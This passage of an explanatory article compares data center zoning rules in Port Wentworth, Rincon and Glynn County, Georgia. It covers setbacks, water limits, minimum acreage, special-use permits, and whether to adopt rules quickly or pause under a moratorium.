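- Developers had to submit cooling plans and proof that they could obtain enough water and power before the city accepted a concept plan.
- Every project needed an application for a regional impact review, even if the state did not require one.
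- Exterior walls could not have vinyl siding or exposed corrugated metal.

City Manager Steve Davis told the council that the revised version kept the industrial-only rule and the 500-foot setback, and that operators could run generators only in emergencies and for monthly daytime tests of 15 to 30 minutes. It is unclear whether the revision kept the by-right status. If it did, the council would not vote on individual projects, though the regional review would still make them public early.

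The 500-foot setback is an improvement on the 75 to 100 feet that Port Wentworth otherwise requires in industrial zones. But the draft measured it to the buildings that house the computers and related equipment, so a developer could argue that outdoor generators and cooling units, which make most of the noise, are allowed closer to homes.

By-right zoning also means that any rezoning to industrial could open land to data centers. On the night it adopted the data center rules, the council rezoned about 97 acres from residential to industrial for owners who wanted to store construction materials there. Railways and wetlands make that land hard to reach, so it is an unlikely data center site. But the owner of a better site could get it rezoned for storage and later sell it to a data center developer.

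Port Wentworth's water supply would limit some data center designs. The city is allowed to pump 232,000 gallons a day from the Floridan aquifer and already uses about 200,000. Davis ruled out groundwater for data centers and suggested treated wastewater, of which the city has about 200,000 gallons a day. That would support a data center of roughly 16 MW with evaporative cooling. A larger one would need a different cooling system or more of the treated river water that Port Wentworth buys from Savannah, so Savannah could supply water to a data center that its council had no vote on.

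Officials' arguments for the ordinance varied in strength. Davis said studies showed that data centers can raise nearby property values, and Councilman Mark Stephens pointed to rising prices in Alpharetta, a prosperous Atlanta suburb with several data centers. Prices there might have risen anyway, so the example is weak evidence of how a data center affects the value of a house across the road. Norton argued more persuasively that a larger tax base could hold down residents' taxes and utility rates. City staff also preferred data centers to warehouses because they bring fewer trucks, a sensible consideration in a city beside the port.

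### Rincon's 200-acre minimum

In March 2026, Rincon's council adopted a definition of data centers and limited them to "contiguously zoned industrial districts or areas" of at least 200 acres, according to The Current GA. Read literally, the 200-acre minimum applies to the continuous block of industrial zoning, which could contain many lots and owners, but the council may have meant it to apply to the data center's own site.

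| Project | If the industrial area must cover 200 acres | If the project's site must cover 200 acres |
|---|---|---|
| 5-acre data center on an isolated industrial lot | Excluded | Excluded |
| 10-acre data center in a 300-acre industrial park | Allowed | Excluded |
| Conversion of one warehouse in that park | Allowed | Excluded |
| Google's 800 acres, if all zoned industrial | Allowed | Allowed |

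On the stricter reading, the rule favors the largest companies. At the price OpenAI paid in Effingham, 200 acres would cost about $110 million before construction. At the power density of OpenAI's campus, the same land could hold 460 MW of data centers. Meta's campus near Social Circle, which Statesboro officials visited, would qualify because it covers 285 acres, according to the Statesboro Herald. Statesboro, by contrast, caps sites at 50 acres.

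A minimum lot size can protect neighbors by keeping data centers off small industrial lots beside houses and leaving room for trees and distance, but it does not require the developer to provide either. Jones County, in central Georgia, combined a 100-acre minimum with 200-foot setbacks, 100-foot buffers, noise restrictions and a plan for closing the site, according to Georgia CEO's *Jones County Planning Board Sends Data Center Amendment to Commissioners* (2026). It is unclear whether Rincon added similar requirements or a special permit.

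A large minimum is counterproductive for the electrical grid because it excludes small projects but allows the campuses that use the most power. If water and electricity were the main concern, a limit on their total use would address it more directly.

### Glynn County's special-use permit

Glynn County, toward the southern end of the coast, included its data center rules in a 235-page rewrite of its zoning code. The county had received no data center proposals. Its commissioners adopted the code unanimously in April 2026, according to The Current GA.

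The new code sets a 50-acre minimum and requires a special-use permit, so the commissioners will vote on each project. Its setback is only 50 feet, while The Current describes 200 to 500 feet from homes as the usual recommendation. On a square 50-acre site, a 50-foot setback on every side would leave about 43 acres for building, while a 500-foot setback would leave about five.

In March, the county's two planning commissions, one for the islands and one for the mainland, had met jointly and unanimously recommended removing the data center section from the vote. They wanted a 120-day moratorium so that a working group could strengthen the section. Critics, including One Hundred Miles, said the draft was vague and offered weak protections. The draft lacked guidance on noise, water, power and stormwater.

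The county commissioners declined to wait but made one change, adding a requirement for "performance metrics" to limit drinking-water use through a closed-loop or similar system that eliminates "continuous discharge or evaporative loss." The clause goes further than Kingsland's closed-loop rule because it addresses evaporation, but it sets no limit in gallons. It could also push developers toward air cooling, which is noisier. The data center section has no noise limit, so neighbors would depend on the conditions attached to each permit.

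The commissioners can use those conditions to demand a wider setback or a decibel limit. This is the best defense of a text with so little detail, although residents and developers can't tell in advance what the county will require.

County spokeswoman Brittany Dozier responded to the complaints about process by noting that data center provisions had appeared in the 3 November 2025 draft and in later drafts in February and March. Kat Montgomery of One Hundred Miles replied that officials had not discussed them at any of the four zoning town halls in December and January. Both accounts can be true. The county had published the rules, but residents would have had to find them in a very long document.

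Montgomery also asked who would get power first in an emergency and who would pay for new infrastructure. Glynn has some control over who pays for roads and water pipes, but little say over electricity. The missing rules on noise and stormwater were more clearly the county's responsibility.

### Whether to write rules at once or pause first

Supporters of each approach say they are preparing for developers who have not yet arrived. When Savannah paused applications, Mayor Van Johnson said the question was "whether we're prepared for the proposals that will come tomorrow," Magtoto reported. Robichaux had similarly argued for Port Wentworth's ordinance, saying that data centers were going to come somewhere in the region, so the city needed reasonable rules.

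Which approach is safer depends partly on what the old code allowed. Port Wentworth's old code did not define data centers. If staff would have treated one as a warehouse, the new ordinance helped residents immediately by requiring data centers to be farther from homes. If the old code excluded any use it did not list, the new ordinance opened the industrial district to data centers for the first time. A pause would have kept developers out while the city worked out which reading was correct.

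If a government adopts modest rules now and improves them later, a developer could also lock in the weaker version by applying in between. Bulloch County's chairman, David Bennett, preferred to wait. He told the Statesboro Herald during the county's first moratorium that it would not look at any project until the county had a plan.

The argument for adopting permanent rules without a pause is that they do not expire. Unless the commissioners extended it, Camden County's six-month pause ran out in November, when its new ordinance was still a draft. Governments can also write detailed rules without a pause, as Statesboro did with its limits on noise and generator testing. Glynn took about five months to go from its first data center draft to the final vote, as long as Savannah's whole moratorium. A pause would have helped Glynn only if officials had used the extra time to discuss the rules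 with residents.

Adopting rules quickly can lead to procedural problems. Kingsland adopted detailed rules in March, but by early May it was preparing to suspend them because of a procedural mistake. Jones County's commissioners voted 5–0 in January to adopt theirs, although some residents had hoped for a moratorium, according to Georgia CEO's *Jones County Commissioners Approve New Data Center Text Amendment Amid Tension* (2026). The county now faces a lawsuit over its hearings.

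A pause can be short. Beauvais told Port Wentworth's planning commission that six Georgia counties had already adopted specific standards the city could consult. Copying and adapting them might have taken a few months, about the delay Alston-Cone requested. A government can still approve data centers after a pause. AJC's *Coweta votes to turn this 800-acre forest into $17B data center campus* (2026) reports that Coweta County imposed a prolonged moratorium and rewrote its code before approving the $17 billion Project Sail. That took 15 months, which helps explain why developers dislike moratoriums even in places that eventually approve their projects.

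Port Wentworth had the weaker case for hurrying. It had no signed project, its planning commission wanted better rules, and by-right zoning would give the council little chance to correct a mistake when a developer applied. Glynn County took less risk because its commissioners can still refuse a permit.

### Little sign of change since July

None of the three governments appears to have adopted a data center moratorium or tightened its rules since OpenAI's announcement. Van Brimmer did not include them among the places with temporary bans in late August. It is unclear whether any of them acted in the autumn.

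Port Wentworth's residents had renewed their request before the announcement. On 21 May, a speaker named Patrick Donivan, probably the planning commissioner who had opposed the ordinance, addressed the council about a petition for a temporary moratorium. Beauvais and another speaker, Debra Puckett, also discussed a moratorium. The City of Port Wentworth's *Regular City Council Minutes* (2026) for that evening record no action on a moratorium.

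Rincon had a chance to revise its rule that summer. The council scheduled a hearing for 13 July, nine days before OpenAI's announcement, on changes to seven chapters of its development code (City of Rincon, *Notice of Public Hearing 23748*, 2026). The draft covered liquor stores, street parking, unsafe signs and car repairs, among other things, but not data centers (City of Rincon, 2026).

Google's purchase of 800 acres in Rincon makes closing the remaining gaps more urgent. The council could still adopt stricter noise, water or setback rules that would apply to the project, unless Google already has a vested right to build under the current zoning. It is unclear how far Google's plans have progressed with the city.
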